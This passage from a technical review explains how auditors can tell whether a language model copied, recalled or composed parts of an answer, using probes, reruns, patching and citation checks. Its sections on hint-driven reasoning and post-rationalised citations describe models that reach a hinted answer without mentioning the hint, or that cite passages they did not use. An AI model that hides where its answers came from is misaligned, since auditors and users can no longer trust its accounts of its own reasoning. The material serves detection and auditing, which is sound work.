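The auditor should train a text-only classifier on the same examples and labels used for the internal signal. If the classifier does as well as the signal, the auditor has no reason to look inside the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a probe for unsafe prompts with a simple classifier of this kind. The classifier counts the words in each prompt, gives rare words more weight and learns how strongly each word predicts the label. The researchers also tried word pairs, sequences of three to five characters and prompt length, then used the version that did best.

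In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. In transfer tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text.

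When labels were based on shared keywords, the probe scored nearly as well as the visible features (0.856 against 0.870), but those labels themselves partly depended on the surface of the text. Copying labels made by text matching carry the same risk.

Hidden states did better in a second test, where the answer was a single word. A model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap with the premises. However, the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without a probe. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference. Output probabilities are therefore a good second baseline for an auditor who can obtain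 them.

Other studies had mixed results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points, and of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-count classifier's, but its 0.03 lead over a baseline fitted to the model's entropy could have been due to chance. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which looked for signs of upcoming choices in hidden states, the probe scored 0.020 and a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice scored 0.195.

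Probes have a clearer advantage when the words are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the abilities that a request calls for. On 220 deceptively worded requests, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a similar gap for sentiment (0.97 against 0.83), where classifiers based on word counts mislabel phrases such as "not bad". In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes were better overall than text classifiers at identifying kinds of reasoning steps. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to express in stock phrases.

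A word-count classifier is too weak a baseline for a copying probe because it doesn't compare the answer with the context. A fair baseline would be a text matcher that also uses the length of the match and checks whether another match predicts a different next token. The matched-prefix test described earlier is stricter because it makes those features identical in both cases.

### Testing on new tasks and kinds of text

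*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow a signal can be. The researchers used the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions as a direction for scoring new answers. A direction from science questions also worked on related school subjects, where it beat the model's own probabilities by 6–20 percentage points. It failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for different kinds of question were nearly at right angles. If they had tested only on more science questions, the signal would have seemed general.

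The choice of comparison also matters. When Armstrong and colleagues compared right answers with no answer at all, the direction was more consistent from question to question but much less useful. In three small models, it picked the right answer 26–35% of the time, compared with 35–44% for the models' own probabilities. The direction mainly detected that an answer was present. A copying probe can fail in the same way. If its training data contrasts copied invoice numbers with ordinary prose, it may learn to detect numbers, so the data should contrast copied numbers with composed ones.

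For an audit of business documents, the auditor could train the signal on invoices and news articles and test it on contracts, emails and code. No source document should contribute text to both sets.

### Random comparisons and interventions

A probe can look successful by luck, especially if a researcher tries every layer and reports the best. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, correct for this by shuffling the labels, searching all the layers again and recording the best score. After *B* shuffles, the estimated chance of such a high score without a real signal is

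p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses a different control, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that only memorises words would learn these labels as easily as the real ones. Copied text contains many names and numbers, so a copying probe needs this control too.

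To show that a component caused the copying, an auditor has to intervene on it, as in the patching test with invoice 9K-2071 described earlier. Patching the copying heads should raise the logit of "2071" more than patching random heads does. Angdembay and colleagues likewise accept a causal claim about a direction only if its effect exceeds that of random directions. A small patching effect would not rule out the copying heads, because self-repair can hide their contribution. An auditor who uses a probe only to flag possible copying can skip this check.

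### Recalibrating for each model

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratio in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. On the same hallucinated token, the ratios of heads at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The ratio for head 13 of layer 30 was near its maximum in one model and near zero in the other. A list of useful heads from one model therefore can't be used to choose heads in another, even if both models have the same number of layers and heads.

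Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector for hallucinations and attempts to bypass safety rules, but did not test it on copying. The detector ignores how a model's attention heads are numbered, and it beat the strongest alternative by up to 0.14 in AUROC on models absent from its training data.

Thresholds can also shift within one model. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, which raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. When they applied that threshold to differently worded prompts, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%, so a new prompt format is another reason to recalibrate.

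### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of copied tokens and flags 2% of the others. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the share *s* of tokens that are copies:

precision = 0.90 × s ÷ (0.90 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)).

The table shows the result for 10,000 tokens.

| Share copied | Copied tokens flagged | Other tokens flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
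| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The detector performs equally well in every row, but in the last row more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. To reach 83% precision in that row, it could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of the tokens that were not copied, one-eleventh of the original rate. Auditors should therefore label a random sample of the documents they are auditing to estimate the share of copied tokens before they set a threshold.

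Applying the detector only to tokens that match the context would raise the share of copied tokens among those it checks, but the 2% error rate might not hold for them. Stock phrases and accidental repetitions are harder to classify than text with no match, so the auditor would have to measure the error rate again on matching text.

### Is the quotation exact?

Comparing a quotation with its source is enough to show whether the quotation is accurate. A character-by-character comparison finds every difference, and edit distance measures how large the differences are. Even a perfect copying detector would add nothing to this check, because a model can change a word while copying a sentence.

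Internal signals can also help identify which passage a quotation came from. If the same clause appears in two contracts, the text alone cannot show which one the model copied, but the positions the copying heads attended to might. Those positions could also provide evidence that the model copied a famous line from the context rather than recalling it from training.

### Did the model use the passage it cites?

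Systems that retrieve documents often ask the model to cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a passage to cite, the citation may be correct but is not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and report it for up to 57% of citations.

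*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with an added control. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added four words of that sentence to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, although the article was still in the context.

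This happened to 9–15% of the cited statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia and 2.9% in one based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further to search for information, with rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model.

The control matters because the model might cite an edited passage for reasons other than the edit. In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another statement. The model cited all of these passages without the planted words and 79–90% of them with the words, so planting had not caused the citations. Without the control, the 79–90% would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues did not subtract such a control, so their 57% may include citations that the planted words did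 not cause.

If the citation moves to the altered passage, matching words can attract a citation. The original citation could still have been faithful, because the model may have read the fact in the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) investigates what triggers a citation. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document, patched activations between the two runs, and measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation or end the sentence. In one example, the question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document states that it is Kampala. The question has the same wording in both runs, but patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question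 was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The hidden state at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's decision to cite depends heavily on whether names in the document match names in the question. The model might cite the document because it mentions Uganda, even if "Kampala" came from the model's weights. They studied one model and mostly short factual questions, so other systems may cite differently.

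Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, leave the model's own citations aside. Their method, MIRAGE, works in three steps:

1. Compare the next-token probabilities with and without the documents, and keep the answer tokens for which they differ most.
2. For each of these tokens, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. Then use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, to find the document tokens that tipped the choice.
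3. Cite the documents that contain the most influential tokens.

Without calibration, MIRAGE agreed with human judgments 83.4% of the time across five languages. A text-only checker with 11 billion parameters did about as well after machine translation into English, at 84.2%, but reached only 68.0% without translation. The human judges decided whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, so the comparison measures whether citations are correct.

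A model's internal signals might help catch unsupported claims that a text checker accepts. In one example, an answer said that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, while the document said that the code stops a siren after it has gone off. The text checker accepted the document as support, probably because the wording was similar. MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the answer enough to cite. However, like other removal tests, MIRAGE misses many facts that the model could get from either of two sources.

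An auditor can often test a citation without the model's internal signals by changing the fact in the cited passage, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes too. If it does, the answer depends on the passage. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the passage, or it may rely on what it learned in training when the two conflict. In that case, the copy score from the original run can provide further evidence.

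### Did the answer come from a hint?

A prompt may contain a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is B". The model may then write reasoning that ends in B without mentioning the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied such cases in three open models with 4–8 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. They labelled the model's reasoning "motivated" if it switched to the hinted answer and "aligned" if it gave that answer both times.

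They then trained probes to tell the two apart in cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. Probes trained on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the full text of the reasoning. Probes trained on the hidden state before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A stronger model might have come closer to the end-of-reasoning probes.

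The probe's accuracy depended on its position in the reasoning. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start, hardly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. An auditor who checked only the middle would have missed the signal.

The labels come from rerunning the model without the hint and comparing the answers, which requires no access to its internals. A probe is useful when rerunning is impractical or when the auditor wants a warning before the model has finished. In the aligned cases, where the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway, neither method can establish whether it used the hint. It may still have taken the answer from the hint, just as it may copy a fact that it also knows.

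The probes may also partly detect wrong answers, because a hint that changes the model's answer often points to a wrong option, while a hint that matches the model's own choice is more often right. Angdembay and colleagues tested detectors against human judgments of unfaithful reasoning. Whether the answer was wrong predicted those judgments with an AUROC of 0.696, higher than the best purpose-built measure, which reached 0.651 only after the researchers reversed its sign. GPT-4o-mini, reading the reasoning, scored 0.782 overall, but only 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on right ones.

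Their own probes worked on wrong answers in one model and on right answers in another. Probes trained on reasoning that models wrote when told to answer first and justify afterwards did not work at all on the human-labelled cases. Probes trained on answers that hints had changed worked in some settings. Copying probes could have a similar problem if their training prompts contain explicit instructions to copy, as some of Eisenstadt and colleagues' prompts do. An auditor should test such a probe on copying that nobody requested before relying on it.

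### Does the source support the summary?

Because this question is only about whether the source supports the summary, the auditor does not need the model that wrote it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave the source, the question and the finished response to a second model, the observer, and averaged its hidden states over the response at a middle layer. They trained a linear probe on 15,090 labelled responses to estimate from this average the probability that a response contained something unsupported.

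The table shows results on 2,700 responses from six models. LettuceDetect is a classifier that marks unsupported stretches of text.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the observer directly, best of four models | 0.728 | not given |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on the best observer | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Average of the probe and LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

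The probe ranked responses better than LettuceDetect, but its F1 score at the default threshold was lower. On summaries alone, it scored 0.838 against LettuceDetect's 0.746. It transferred poorly to summaries from another dataset, scoring 0.643–0.704 across the four observers. Its F1 was also lower when unsupported content was rarer. About 35% of all the responses contained such content, but for two of the six models only about 10% did, and the probe's F1 on those two models' responses fell to 0.40.

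The probe judges a whole response, so an auditor still has to find the unsupported claim. LettuceDetect or a careful reader can do that.

### What access the auditor needs

Most of the signals in this field need the model's weights. For a closed model, the provider would have to run the tests, and the auditor could check its work by including cases with known answers, such as random strings to copy. Other tests need less access:

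| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Finished text and its sources | match the wording, check support, have a second model reread the text |
| Permission to rerun the model | change or remove passages and hints |
| Output probabilities | measure uncertainty and how much each token depends on the context |
| Weights, or tests run by the provider | compute copy scores, apply probes, patch heads |

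When a second model rereads a text as an observer, its hidden states reflect how it processed the text and contain no record of how the text was produced. If one model copied "Turin is in Italy" from a document, another recalled the same words, and a person wrote them independently, the observer would receive the same text and give the same score each time. Rereading can therefore help determine whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the writer copied the claim, recalled it or used the cited passage.

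An auditor can learn much more by rereading the text with the original model. Running that model over the exact prompt and answer recreates its attention patterns and hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. The auditor needs the same version of the model and the full prompt, including any operator instructions hidden from the user. Numerical precision can also matter. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a probe at one precision and applied it at another, its AUROC fell by 0.02–0.16. Even an exact replay cannot show whether the operator or the model wrote the opening of the answer, so the auditor would need a log for that.

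### Auditing the invoice answer

The invoice reads "Invoice 7Q-4418: three pumps at 240 euros each, delivered to Turin", and the model answers "Invoice 7Q-4418 comes to 720 euros, delivered in Italy." Suppose the auditor has the model's weights and the full prompt. The auditor matches the answer's text against the prompt, changes one item in the invoice at a time, reruns the model, and computes copy scores from a replay of the original answer. The results below are invented for illustration.

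| Words | Evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | matches, but the user's request also contains the word | unresolved | low |
| 7Q-4418 | becomes 9K-2071 when the invoice does; patching the copying heads has the same effect on the logits | copied | very high |
| comes | not in the invoice | composed | high |
| to | matches "delivered to", but the copy score is near zero | composed, accidental repetition | high |
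| 720 | not in the invoice; becomes 960 when "three" becomes "four" | composed from the context | very high |
| euros | becomes "dollars" when the invoice does; high copy score | copied | moderate |
| delivered | stays the same when the invoice says "shipped"; low copy score | composed, accidental repetition | moderate |
| in | not in the invoice | composed | high |
| Italy | not in the invoice; becomes "France" when Turin becomes Lyon | recalled, on a cue from the context | high |

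The auditor can be more confident that the model copied the invoice number than that it copied "euros", because a model could hardly produce an arbitrary string without copying it. The currency clearly came from the invoice, but the model might have identified which currency applied and then generated the usual word for it. The auditor can be only moderately confident that the model composed "delivered", because the rerun used a different invoice and the model may have composed the word there but copied it in the original.

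If the invoice also stated that Turin is in Italy, the verdict on "Italy" would change to "either source".

Text matching alone would have given the same verdicts on "7Q-4418" and "720". It would also have shown that "Italy" does not appear in the invoice. The internal signals changed the verdict only for "to", "euros" and "delivered", which matter least to anyone checking the invoice. The signals would be more useful in a long answer with quoted contract clauses and several possible sources.

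These verdicts don't show whether the answer is true. If the supplier mistyped the invoice number, the model copied the mistake. The total of 720 euros is correct although the model composed it, and "Italy" is correct although the invoice never mentions the country. To check the facts, the auditor would compare the invoice number with the supplier's records, redo the multiplication and look up which country Turin is in. An auditor who trusted copied words and doubted composed ones would accept a mistyped number and question the correct total.
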